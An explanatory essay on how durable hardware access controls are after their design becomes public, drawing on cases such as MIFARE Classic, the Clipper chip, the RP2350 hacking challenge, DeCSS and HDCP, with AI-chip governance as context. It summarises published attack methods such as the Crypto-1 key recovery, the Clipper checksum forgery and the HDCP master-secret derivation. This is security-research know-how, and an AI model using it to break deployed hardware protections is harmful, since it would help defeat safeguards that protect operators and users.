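# How long chip-level access controls last once their design is disclosed

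## What a chip-level access control is and what disclosure reveals

A chip-level access control uses hardware, or firmware rooted in hardware, to restrict who may use a chip, for what purpose, or with which data. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device. Most people carry several of these controls. The SIM in a phone identifies an account to the network, a contactless card opens a station gate, and an iPhone starts only an operating system that Apple has signed. Pay-TV decoders, games consoles and printers also contain them. The chip in a toner cartridge, for example, allows the printer to reject cheaper copies.

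Makers often give these devices to the people whose behaviour they want to limit, and some of those people find out how the devices work. Design disclosure is the point at which outsiders learn this, and its effects vary a great deal. *Tamper Resistance* (2020), the security engineer Ross Anderson's survey of thirty years of attack and defence, recounts how reverse engineers worked out the Mifare card, a contactless chip, and compromised many building locks and transport tickets. IBM documented the architecture of its bank security modules from the beginning, yet Anderson's own team never found a way through the hardware of the leading model. This difference has some political importance now that US policymakers are considering similar controls for AI chips.

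### Keys, signatures and nonces

Nearly all such controls depend on a key, a number too long for anyone to guess. In symmetric cryptography, both sides hold the same key. Either side can decrypt what the other encrypts, and either can compute a short check value that only a holder of the key could have produced. The circuits are small enough for a cheap card. But a thief can steal the key from either side, including the one doing the checking.

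Public-key signatures remove that drawback. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. Software makers usually sign a hash of a program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program does. A device that only checks signatures therefore holds no secret that an attacker could use to forge them, but an attacker who can replace the stored public key with his own can still make the device accept his programs.

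Neither method by itself prevents a replay attack, in which somebody records a valid message and sends it again. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number used only once. The checker sends a new random number each time and accepts only an answer computed from it. A counter can also prevent replays. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe an encrypted link on which both ends advance a counter with every message, so a recorded message does not decrypt when it is sent again.

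### The parts of a control

The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs. The factory fixes it in the silicon, and according to Apple's *Glossary* neither Apple nor an attacker can alter it afterwards. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how a phone's boot ROM uses the Apple public key it contains to check the signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs and checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the same way. This process, in which each piece of software runs only if it carries a valid signature, is called secure boot.

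The boot ROM is a root of trust, the part of a chip that all the other security checks assume works correctly and that nothing checks. NIST, the US standards agency, gives one definition in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "A starting point that is implicitly trusted". NIST's project page, *Roots of Trust*, explains that a root of trust is desirable because a software security mechanism depends on every component beneath it, and a flaw in any of them can defeat it. The boot ROM can't be changed, which prevents attackers from altering it but also prevents the maker from fixing mistakes in it for the life of the chip.

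Fuses are tiny links on the chip that the factory burns to record a value that is meant to be permanent. Makers use them to shut off factory test circuits and to store keys. How permanent the value is depends somewhat on the attacker's equipment. Anderson describes laboratories repairing a blown fuse, or reading fuses directly after stripping the chip layer by layer. Stripping destroys the chip, so it is of limited use against a key stored only on that chip.

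Recent iPhones hold keys of both sorts. Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, which covers the isolated security processor inside the main chip, describes a unique ID that differs on every device and a group ID that all devices with the same chip model share. Software can use these keys through the encryption hardware but can't read them. In newer models, the Secure Enclave generates the unique ID itself during manufacture, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy that could leak.

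A chip may also have to show a distant party what it is and what software it runs. It does this through attestation, a signed statement of those facts that the distant party checks. The internet standard *RFC 9334* calls the chip the attester and its statement the evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the chip. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor for AI, the factory burns a different private key into the fuses of each unit, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, as the software firm Edgeless Systems explains. The H100 hashes its firmware during start-up and signs the result when asked. The system depends on the private key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could sign a false statement on their own computer.

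Attestation often accompanies a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to hide data and code from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current form, in which the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, protecting both users' prompts and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model).

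A device's packaging can make it tamper-resistant, meaning that it withstands physical interference, or tamper-evident, meaning that it shows afterwards that interference took place, which is useful only if somebody inspects the device.

### What a control is for

The same parts serve three purposes. One is to restrict who uses a chip, as a pay-TV card does by limiting a decoder to paying subscribers. An off-switch, which stops a chip unless it holds a current authorisation, also serves this purpose.

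Access controls can also restrict what a chip computes. Secure boot does this by excluding unapproved software, and some manufacturers use such restrictions to sell one product at several levels of performance. Anderson notes that in 2017 Tesla temporarily unlocked existing battery performance in some of its cars so that owners could get out of the path of Hurricane Irma.

A TEE does the remaining job of keeping data on the chip secret. Proposals for AI chips also cover the first two jobs. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists location verification (checking where a chip is by timing its reply to a known server), caps on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, and licences that run out with use.

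These controls fail differently. If somebody defeats an off-switch and the maker restores it a month later, the maker has lost a month of control, but if somebody copies protected data, the maker can't undo it. The controls also guard against different opponents. The Secure Enclave protects the phone's owner against thieves, while a pay-TV card protects the broadcaster against the card's holder, who can work on the card at home for as long as they like.

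### How a design gets out

Reverse engineering means working out a design from the finished product, by taking it apart or by measuring it while it runs. Anderson put the price of having a Chinese laboratory reconstruct a chip's circuits at 30 cents per gate, the basic logic element. A typical smartcard has about 100,000 gates, so a complete working simulation cost about $30,000. He also observes that almost none of the attacks on smartcards used inside information, and that most started with a card bought at retail. If that is right, the industry's non-disclosure agreements and staff vetting gave it little protection.

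A maker or a researcher can disclose a design openly by publishing it. Intel published how SGX, its TEE for ordinary processors, works, and Arm did the same for the core of TrustZone, its equivalent for phones. Researchers then found attacks on both. Anderson judges that the products improved as a result, because most of the researchers told the makers first. Partial publication can also reveal a lot. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper chips works from fragmentary sources, because there is no public specification.

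Leaks are disclosures that the maker did not intend and that required no reverse engineering. The source code of iBoot appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2018, according to *OS*, a reference work on Apple's system software. A more damaging case involved keys rather than a design. Anderson relates, from Edward Snowden's disclosures, that the British signals agency GCHQ broke into the systems that the card maker Gemalto used to load keys into SIMs, and stole the keys of millions of cards. No shield on the chip would have helped, because GCHQ took the keys before the cards reached customers.

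The damage depends less on how information gets out than on which of four things it reveals: the algorithm, the implementation, a single device's key, or a shared secret. The algorithm is the mathematical recipe. The implementation is the particular circuits and code that carry it out, including any mistakes. When a key gets out, the damage depends mainly on whether it belongs to one device or is a shared secret, meaning one key or hidden value on which many devices depend.

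News reports tend to blur the difference between disclosing a chip's design and disclosing its secret keys. In August 2017, MacRumors (2017) reported that a hacker had released a decryption key for the iPhone's Secure Enclave. That key decrypted the Enclave's firmware, which let outsiders examine the implementation. The security of users' files depends on a different key, the unique ID in each phone, which had not been disclosed.

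### One door card, four losses

Suppose an office has issued 5,000 contactless door cards. When a card comes near, the reader sends it a nonce. The card uses an algorithm to combine the nonce with its stored key, then returns the result. The reader does the same calculation and opens the door if the results match.

If only the algorithm is disclosed and it is a good one, the doors are no less secure, because a stranger still lacks the key. Designers aim for this under Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. If the algorithm is weak, however, disclosure lets people discover the weakness, and they may then be able to calculate keys from overheard answers.

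Suppose instead that the implementation is disclosed, revealing that the reader's nonces repeat every few hundred openings. Even if the algorithm is flawless and the keys are still secret, an attacker can record a card's responses and replay one when its nonce repeats. Every door with that reader has the flaw, but the attacker needs new recordings for each card he wants to imitate, and a software update to the reader might fix the problem.

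Someone who obtains one card's key can make a duplicate that opens whatever the original opened. Once the office notices, it strikes the card off the list, and the other 4,999 employees don't have to do anything. Withdrawing trust from a key or device known to be compromised is called revocation.

If all 5,000 cards contain the same key, anyone who extracts it from one card can forge cards for anybody in the building, or for people who don't exist. Revoking the original card doesn't stop the forgeries, because they don't depend on it. The office has to change the key everywhere, and if the cards can't accept a new key, it has to replace them all. Giving each card its own key doesn't help if the readers calculate those keys from one master key, because the shared secret is then in the readers instead of the cards.

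Real systems differ in the same way. Anderson writes that pay-TV cards often had a universal shared key, so breaking one card let a pirate make many counterfeits, whereas someone who breaks a bank smartcard can steal only from that card's account.

### Measuring how long a control lasts

Durability is better treated as five measurements than as one.

The most obvious measure of how long a control lasts is the time from its release to the first break. This can mislead, since a control may have survived only because nobody wanted to break it. Smartcard makers did little about serious attack until about 1995. This did them no harm while the cards served only as SIMs, because a successful hacker could do no more than charge calls to his own account. But in 1993 broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been picking up from British satellite channels, and many young computer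 scientists began to take an interest in pay-TV cards. The measure also tends to overstate how long a control lasted, because published dates record when a break became known, and a pirate with a working method has good reason to keep quiet.

The fixed cost is the cost of the equipment, skilled labour and failed attempts needed for the first successful break. It can rise or fall. In 2007 Anderson thought an attacker on a good single-chip product could face a year's delay and a budget of over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2019 he suspected that the cost of cloning a smartcard would fall through the tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps to less than ten thousand, because chip-testing equipment had kept improving while security chips had not.

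The cost per chip is the cost of repeating the break on each additional chip. With a fixed cost *F* and a cost per chip *c*, breaking *n* chips costs *F* + *cn* in total, or *F*/*n* + *c* per chip. If *F* is the cost of Anderson's $30,000 simulation, it adds $3,000 per card when spread over ten cards and 30 cents per card when spread over 100,000. The rest of the cost per card is *c*, which in his example is the cost of reading out one card's memory. *F* therefore matters most to an attacker who wants to get into a single bank account, and *c* to one who wants to supply a whole market.

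The next factor is the share of devices affected, which may be one unit, one production run, or everything the maker has sold with that design. This is separate from the effort needed per chip, since a flaw may exist in every unit and still take a week in a laboratory to exploit on each one.

The last factor is whether the maker can repair the break, or at least detect it. SIMs and pay-TV cards are cheap parts that plug into expensive equipment, so an operator can replace them fairly quickly. Pay-TV companies also kept spare keys and algorithms in the unused memory of their cards and switched to them over the air whenever pirate cards appeared, which cut off the pirates' customers until somebody repeated the attack. Detection is useful even without repair. For example, if one card is used at two doors in the same minute, an office's security staff can tell that there is a duplicate.

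Calling a device "broken" is not very informative without these measurements. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant computer that banks used to guard customers' PINs, was the first commercial product to pass the US government's highest level of physical tests. But Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could extract PINs or keys by sending a series of permitted commands to the banking software that most buyers ran. This attack broke the 4758 without defeating its hardware, so the certificate, which covered only the hardware, was still accurate.

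The iPhone 5c is broken in a different sense. In March 2016 the director of the FBI claimed that the bureau could not unlock one without Apple's help, and by August Anderson's colleague Sergei Skorobogatov had a working attack. The attack bypassed the limit on passcode guesses but did not read the chip's key. It required possession of the phone and removal of its memory chip, and each additional phone required the same work.

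## Secret designs and secret keys

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed the rule that only the key of a military cipher should have to stay secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon restated it in 1949 as "the enemy knows the system".

### Why keys make better secrets

A chip's design will probably get out while the product is still in use, because so many people have it. Engineers and factories have copies, and in a sense so does every customer, since the circuits are in the product. A former official at the National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that people there assumed the Kremlin would receive serial number 1 of any new device.

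Replacing a design is expensive because the maker has to develop and manufacture a new one and get it to everybody who has the old one. If two kinds of device have to work together, as cards and readers do, the maker may have to replace both. By contrast, few people need to hold a key, and in most systems the owner can choose another in seconds. Security should therefore depend on the key, which is easier to keep secret and cheaper to replace.

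This conclusion requires designers to build systems that would survive disclosure, but it leaves open whether they should disclose anything, although people often read it more broadly. The NSA has kept many of its own ciphers secret, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the ciphers would remain secure if they leaked. The case for publishing also depends on outsiders finding mistakes the designers missed and reporting them before somebody exploits them. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one product to the next.

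The premise that keys are easy to change is the weakest one for chips. An army can issue new keys every morning, but a key burned into a chip's fuses at the factory lasts as long as the chip. If someone extracts it, the maker can only stop trusting that chip. The principle still supports relying on secret keys rather than a secret design, mainly because each chip can have a different key, whereas all the chips share the design.

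### MIFARE Classic

The reverse-engineered Mifare card is the MIFARE Classic, which Philips introduced in 1994 and its spin-off NXP kept selling. Passengers used it as the Oyster card in London and the CharlieCard in Boston, and many offices used it for their doors. The card and reader each use a cipher called Crypto-1 to prove that they know the same 48-bit key. Philips and NXP never published the cipher, and it stayed out of public view for 14 years while they shipped more than a billion units.

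The designers had a commercial reason to use a home-made cipher. Nohl, Evans and colleagues report in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that the chip cost half a euro, while tags with longer keys and an established cipher cost at least twice as much. Crypto-1 occupied about 400 gates, compared with 3,400 for the smallest known circuit for AES, the US government's standard cipher.

The same team, two researchers at the University of Virginia and two members of the Chaos Computer Club in Berlin, recovered the cipher from the silicon. They needed some cards, polishing materials, an ordinary optical microscope and image-matching software. The chip had several thousand gates but only about 70 types, so software could do most of the identification. The team reconstructed only the corner that held the cryptography. They found no tamper-proofing and no attempt to disguise the circuits.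 They announced the result on 28 December 2007, according to the University of Virginia Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008).

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands soon recovered the full cipher without opening a chip. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008), which appeared after a Dutch court refused NXP's request to stop it, describes how they worked from the radio traffic between cards and readers, using a home-built device that cost about €40. They also drew on the Berlin talk, which had revealed part of the design, and on a description of Hitag2, another NXP cipher with a very similar structure, which was already on the internet.

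### What 48 bits means

A 48-bit key has 2⁴⁸ possible values, about 281 trillion. While the cipher was secret, an attacker could test a guess only by trying it on a real card or reader, which took about six milliseconds. *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015) puts the full search at more than 44,000 years, although six milliseconds a guess works out closer to 53,000. Anyone who knew the cipher could record a couple of exchanges and then test guesses on their own equipment, as fast as that equipment allowed.

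Nohl's group used an array of 64 programmable chips, which Nohl (2008) priced at a modest $100,000. Tezcan (2017), in *Brute Force Cryptanalysis of MIFARE Classic Cards on GPU*, later cut the search to a few hours on one consumer graphics card.

| Where the attacker tests guesses | Time to try every key | Source |
|---|---|---|
| On a real card | more than 44,000 years | Meijer and Verdult |
| On a $100 key cracker (2007 estimate) | about a week | Meijer and Verdult |
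| On a $100,000 array (2008) | under 50 minutes | Nohl and colleagues |
| On one graphics card (2017) | 5 to 7 hours | Tezcan |

Secrecy therefore did protect these cards, because attackers could test keys only as fast as the card allowed, not as fast as their own hardware could. But disclosure removed that protection from every card at once. A longer key would have kept the search slow after disclosure, since each extra bit doubles the work. At the speed of the $100,000 array, a 64-bit key would take about six years and an 80-bit key about 400,000 years. Cryptographers had known for some time that 48 bits were too few. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had demonstrated a machine that searched 56-bit keys, which are 256 times as numerous as 48-bit keys.

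The card had weaknesses besides its key length. Its nonces came from a 16-bit generator that repeated every 0.6 seconds, after 65,535 values. The generator restarted from the same state whenever the card powered up, so an attacker who controlled the timing could get the same nonce repeatedly. The card also combined its key with its public identity number so simply that one precomputed table would work for every card. Nohl and his colleagues thought this could make even bus tickets profitable to attack.

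Garcia and colleagues at Radboud found a worse flaw in Crypto-1. Each output bit depends on only 20 of the 48 bits in the cipher's internal state, and all 20 are in odd-numbered positions. They used this regularity to split the problem into two lists of about half a million entries each. They could then recover a key without a card, in under a second on an ordinary computer, using about 8 MB of memory and one or two attempted log-ins at a genuine reader. A longer key alone would probably not have prevented this, because the attack exploits the cipher's layout.

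Philips could have avoided some of the flaws at little expense. Nohl and colleagues estimated that a 64-bit cipher with much better random numbers would have fitted in the same area of silicon, although they thought no such fix would make the card suitable for high-security uses. This is decent evidence that outside review finds mistakes, but it isn't conclusive, because Philips may have known about some of the flaws and preferred a cheap card.

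### The hardened card

As part of its response, NXP released a hardened version, the MIFARE Classic EV1, in 2014. It had a proper random number generator and no longer sent an encrypted error message that had helped attackers. But it still used Crypto-1 so that it would work with readers already installed on doors and ticket gates.

Within about a year, Meijer and Verdult had recovered keys from hardened cards in about five minutes on a laptop, after a few minutes of radio contact with the card. They cut the search by a factor of about 260,000, from 2⁴⁸ possibilities to about 2³⁰. The attacker had to know one of the card's keys beforehand, which was usually easy because most operators had left factory default keys in unused parts of the memory. The flaw lay in the cipher and in a compulsory step of the protocol, so the only real remedy was to change the protocol on every card and reader.

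Many operators hadn't done that. Almost eight years after the Berlin talk, the Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless smartcard, and its users included prisons and nuclear power stations. Its continued use supports the premise that designs are expensive to replace.

Copying a card didn't guarantee free travel. Garcia's team pointed out that Oyster and its Dutch counterpart also had central computers that recorded journeys and looked for signs of cloning. An office door with an offline reader has no such central check.

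### The Clipper chip

Unlike MIFARE Classic, which had a weak cipher, the Clipper chip is an example of what happens when the government or a company discloses a strong one. The White House announced the chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting the police listen with legal authority. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key, and classified the design.

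Each Clipper chip had its own key, and two government agencies were to hold half of it each. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit string called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call (encrypted under the chip's own key) and a 16-bit checksum, a short value for detecting errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field under another key, shared by many chips, before sending it. Investigators could use the serial number to request the two halves of the chip's key from the agencies, and then recover the key for the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the chips had an access control built in: the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had received a field with a correct checksum.

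In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the flaw and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 passes the test. On the prototype card that Blaze examined, finding such a string took about 42 minutes on average. A receiving chip would accept the string and decrypt the call as usual, but the police would get nothing useful from it. The delay was less awkward for stored files or email than for a telephone call. Blaze found the flaw without knowing how Skipjack worked or how the chip computed its checksum.

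The government classified Skipjack to prevent other manufacturers from building compatible devices that left out the access field, not because it feared that the cipher was weak. Five outside cryptographers whom it allowed to examine the design in 1993 reported that the cipher's strength didn't depend on secrecy. The secrecy was meant to protect the access control, but Blaze got round that control while the design was still secret.

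The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds (repetitions of its scrambling step), but it was only slightly faster than trying every key. One round is an uncomfortably small margin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. Its 80-bit key is now too short for new systems, as was foreseeable in 1993.

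Skipjack therefore survived the publication of its design, while the access mechanism around it failed before publication. Clipper had few users by 1998, so criminals had little reason to look for weaknesses, but academic cryptographers had plenty, since breaking an NSA cipher would have made their reputations. The access mechanism failed because its checksum was only 16 bits long. The serial number, the encrypted key and the checksum together take up exactly 128 bits, so the checksum presumably got what the other two left. Designers of access controls often have to make such compromises for cost or compatibility, and a strong cipher does not correct them.

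### The case for secrecy

Still, 14 years is a long time, and a transit agency that bought half-euro cards in 1994 and replaced them in 2007 could reasonably think the secret cipher had served it well, provided no criminal group had quietly worked it out in the meantime. Even Nohl allowed that obscurity adds security in the short run, although he thought the lack of peer review hurts later. The maker of a product that sells for three years may care mostly about the short run.

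Secrecy can also add to the one-time work of breaking a chip. Nohl's group thought disguising the circuits would make their method harder but still feasible, though they didn't know how much harder. The circuits in recent processors are also far too small to see with an optical microscope. But an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole processor. The Crypto-1 team reconstructed only part of its chip, which measured one square millimetre.

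In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson used a result from the study of software reliability to argue that openness helps attackers and defenders equally. In a large system with many bugs, after *t* hours of testing, further testing finds failures at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. Suppose secrecy makes each bug λ times harder to find, both for attackers and for the outsiders who test the product for the maker. The testers' *t* hours then achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours on an open system, so someone with full access would now find failures at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. Attackers without full access work λ times more slowly, so they find failures at a rate of *K*/*t*, the same as if the system were open.

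Anderson offered this as a baseline and expected real products to depart from it. Secrecy helps, for example, when the maker's own staff do most of the testing, because they can read the design and attackers can't. A maker that ignores bug reports gains little from openness. Chips also depart from the baseline because the maker often can't remove a flaw from units it has already sold. The argument for openness is therefore much stronger before a chip is manufactured than after it has sold widely.

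Peter Swire, an American law professor, instead considered how often attackers can try in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). A hidden defence is most useful against a first attack, as a covered pit catches somebody who has never heard of it. It becomes less useful as the number of attacks grows, as attackers learn from each attempt, and as they share what they learn. It regains some value if the defender can change it between attacks.

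By those criteria, the MIFARE Classic was a poor candidate for secrecy. Anybody could buy cards, experiment on them at home undetected, and share the results online, and NXP couldn't alter the cards people were already carrying. The rules a transit operator's central computer uses to spot cloned cards are a much better candidate, since each experiment risks detection and the operator can change the rules overnight. It makes sense to keep those rules secret while publishing the cipher. Neither model can be used to calculate how many months or dollars secrecy is worth for a particular chip, because nobody seems to have measured a λ for hardware.

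### Inviting attack on the RP2350

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small, cheap computers, recently tried openness with its own chip, the RP2350, launched in August 2024. The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor for running a single device such as a lock or a sensor. It has secure boot and a one-time-programmable memory for keys. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from that memory within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

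Four entries succeeded, and the company was impressed enough to pay $20,000 for each. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes these and a fifth weakness, which came from Hextree, a team the company had hired to test the chip. All of the attacks required physical access:

- Aedan Cullen interfered with the power supply while the chip was reading its security settings, which turned its debugging functions back on.
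- Marius Muench used a momentary drop in voltage to make the boot ROM run unsigned code. This took him several months and many dead ends.
- Kévin Courdesses built a laser system on a limited budget and disrupted the signature check without triggering the chip's glitch detectors.
- Hextree disturbed the start-up code with electromagnetic pulses, which also got past the detectors.
- IOActive, a security firm, imaged the memory with a focused ion beam and came close to reading it directly, although its method couldn't yet separate neighbouring bits.

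The company admitted that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked and how much laser attacks cost. Customers could block Muench's attack by changing a setting, and Hextree's by giving up updates over USB. They could make IOActive's attack harder by storing secrets in a redundant form. They had no defence against Cullen's or Courdesses's attacks until the company redesigned the chip.

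CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025) reported that the redesigned chip, called A4, came out in July 2025. Elektor's *RP2350 A4 Stepping* lists fixes for the flaws that Cullen, Muench, Courdesses and Hextree had found, but not for IOActive's attack, which exploited a physical property of an off-the-shelf memory block. IOActive believed the technique would work broadly on memories of this type, so other manufacturers' chips may have the same problem.

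Raspberry Pi fixed two flaws that could not otherwise be fixed within a year of launch, for $80,000 in prizes plus the cost of Hextree's work and a new version of the chip. This looks like good value. It is less clear how much openness contributed, since a private test by the same people might have found the same flaws, but nobody tried this. Owners of earlier chips were also left with the flaws, which were now public. When a reader objected that the policy publicised exploits, Eben Upton, the chief executive, agreed, and added that the best strategy might change as more vulnerable devices came into use. Anderson seems to make much the same point about timing.

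A second challenge began in July 2025, targeting the software that decrypts a customer's program when the chip starts. Entrants had to recover its AES key by measuring the chip's power consumption. After almost six months nobody had won, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, so the company switched off one of the main protections to make the task easier. It later extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of an early winner is only mildly encouraging, because the $20,000 prize is a small budget for a serious laboratory, and anyone who could sell the key for more would have no reason to enter.

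### Open roots of trust

The RP2350 is only partly an open design, since it contains components that Raspberry Pi bought from other companies. Two projects go further by publishing the circuits of the root of trust. Google announced OpenTitan in 2019 with lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge. OpenTitan is a complete small security chip, and the project publishes its logic design, firmware and tests. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. Caliptra is a block for use inside larger data-centre chips, where it measures the firmware during start-up and provides the signed evidence for attestation.

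Both projects follow Kerckhoffs's principle closely. Each chip holds its own secrets, and the designers assume that attackers have read everything else. A buyer's engineers can also examine the root of trust instead of relying on the maker's word. However, both projects are too new for the absence of a famous break to mean much, since Crypto-1 also had no publicly known break after a decade.

Besides exposing bugs, publishing a design can help other parties satisfy themselves that it contains no back door. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a tamper-protected device that would let AI developers prove to others, including rival governments, how they had used their chips. They want the device to be open source largely for this reason. A secret design couldn't provide this assurance even if it were perfectly secure, because only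 the party that kept the secret could know there was no back door.

### What publication cannot fix

Reviewers of a published design can find a short key, a predictable nonce, a 16-bit checksum or a boot ROM that doesn't check its inputs carefully enough. They are less able to find weaknesses that come from the physics of the finished chip. Even if the circuit diagram is correct, the chip's power consumption can reveal its key, or a laser can make it skip a step. Reviewers can recommend countermeasures, but someone has to attack a real chip to find out whether they work, as Raspberry Pi discovered with its glitch detectors.

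Some attacks work whether the cipher is secret or published, because they don't depend on a flaw in the cipher or a lost key. In a relay attack, two people pass messages between a reader and a distant card, so the reader treats the card as present. Nohl and colleagues point out that no encryption, however strong, prevents this. To detect the relay, the reader has to measure how long the reply takes.

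A factory might also make a chip that differs from the published design, by accident or on somebody's instructions, and the chip would still run the usual software. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat independent verification of the working system and the absence of back doors as separate requirements. An auditor could take sample chips apart, photograph the layers and compare the circuits with the published ones, much as the Crypto-1 team did without a published design. This destroys the samples, so the auditor would still have to infer that the chips left in service are the same.

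## Shared secrets and the cost of repeating a break

An attacker who extracts a key by taking a chip apart usually ruins the chip. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how many other devices the key opens, which is why pirates found pay-TV cards much more rewarding than bank cards.

### The cost of each unlocked chip

An attacker who spreads the fixed cost *F* over *n* chips pays *F*/*n* + *m* per chip, where *m* (written *c* earlier) is the added cost of unlocking each chip. If unlocking a chip adds *V* to its value, the control deters a profit-seeking attacker only while *F*/*n* + *m* is greater than *V*.

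If *m* is less than *V*, the attack is profitable once the attacker has more than *F*/(*V* − *m*) chips to unlock. If *m* is greater than *V*, it is never profitable, however many chips there are.

Suppose a hypothetical device costs $1 million to break the first time and is worth $200 more unlocked. Repeating the break on another device might cost $1 if all the devices share a key, since the attacker only has to send the customer a file, or $500 if each device has its own key, since a technician has to spend a day in a laboratory.

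| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip with a shared key | Cost per chip with separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,001 | $1,000,500 |
| 100 | $10,001 | $10,500 |
| 10,000 | $101 | $600 |
| 1,000,000 | $2 | $501 |

With a shared key, the attacker profits from the 5,026th chip onwards. If the maker doubles *F* to $2 million, the attacker needs 10,051 customers instead, which is not much of an obstacle in a market of millions. With separate keys, the attacker always loses money, even if somebody else pays for the research. So the maker of a mass-market device should usually care more about *m* than *F*.

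But this depends on the device being cheap. If unlocking it added $20,000 to its value, separate keys at $500 each would stop deterring attackers at the 52nd chip.

The model is also too favorable to the maker in one respect, since it assumes that the people who spend *F* need to earn it back. Academics and hobbyists often do the first break out of curiosity or for the reputation, and publish the result. For everyone after them, *F* is zero, and only *m* and the legal risk remain. Attackers also get quicker with practice, which lowers *m*.

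### CSS and the DVD

The Content Scrambling System (CSS), which encrypted films on DVDs, is about as close as a real system gets to the shared-key column. The industry issued around 400 player keys to manufacturers. Each disc stored its own key encrypted separately under every player key, so any licensed player could recover it. A single player key could therefore decrypt every disc on sale.

In 1999 three people, including 15-year-old Norwegian Jon Lech Johansen, broke CSS and produced DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. *Copy-Protection Game Changes From Whac-A-Mole to Keep Away* (2007) recounts that attempts to suppress the program led opponents to print the algorithm on T-shirts and turn it into an epic poem in haiku stanzas. DeCSS relied on a poorly protected key from a software player. The industry could in principle have left that key off new discs, but CSS keys were only 40 bits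 long and the cipher was weak, so within weeks cryptanalysts had found ways to work out other keys on an ordinary PC.

From then on, *m* was the effort of downloading a program. The studios went to court over DeCSS but couldn't change the discs and players people already owned, so they kept CSS for DVDs and hoped a different system would protect the next format.

### HDCP's forty keys

A system's shared secret isn't always obvious. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television. Every HDCP device has its own private key, and the licensing authority can revoke a leaked key by adding it to a blacklist. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that HDCP nevertheless has a shared secret.

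The authority computes every device's private key from one master secret, a square table of numbers. A toy version has two rows and two columns:

```
S = | 3  5 |
    | 5  2 |
```

Each device also has a public key, which in the toy example is a pair of numbers. The authority computes the device's private key by multiplying each row of *S* by the public key, entry by entry, and adding the products. A player with public key (1, 2) receives the private key (3×1 + 5×2, 5×1 + 2×2), which is (13, 9). A television with public key (3, 1) receives (14, 17).

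When somebody connects the player and the television, they swap public keys, and each combines its own private key with the other's public key. The player computes 13×3 + 9×1 = 48. The television computes 14×1 + 17×2 = 48. They now share a number that they never sent over the cable. The answers always agree because *S* is symmetric, with the same number, 5, in both off-diagonal corners.

Now suppose an attacker has extracted both private keys. If the top row of *S* is (*p*, *q*), the attacker knows from the player that *p* + 2*q* = 13 and from the television that 3*p* + *q* = 14, so *p* is 3 and *q* is 5. The bottom row follows in the same way. The attacker can then use *S* to compute the private key (11, 12) of a device with public key (2, 1), without touching that device.

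The second device helps the attacker only if its public key is not a multiple of the first's. If the television's public key had been (2, 4), double the player's, its private key would have been (26, 18), also double the player's, and the attacker would have learned nothing new.

The real table has 40 rows and 40 columns of 56-bit numbers, and each public key consists of 20 ones and 20 zeros. Forty sufficiently different devices therefore give the attacker enough equations, which a desktop computer can solve in seconds. In simulations, Crosby and colleagues found that 40 random devices would be enough about 30% of the time, 44 devices 94%, and 50 devices 99.9%. An attacker can check whether a set of devices is enough before opening any of them, because HDCP devices disclose their public keys freely.

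Opening 40 devices would take a while, but under the licence agreement a manufacturer could simply buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000. Every licensee could then work out the licensing authority's master secret from the keys it had bought, and only a contract prohibited this.

The blacklist was no help, because anyone with the master secret could make new keys that weren't on it. Having the authority sign each public key would have stopped people from inventing new keys, but not from eavesdropping or from cloning an existing device.

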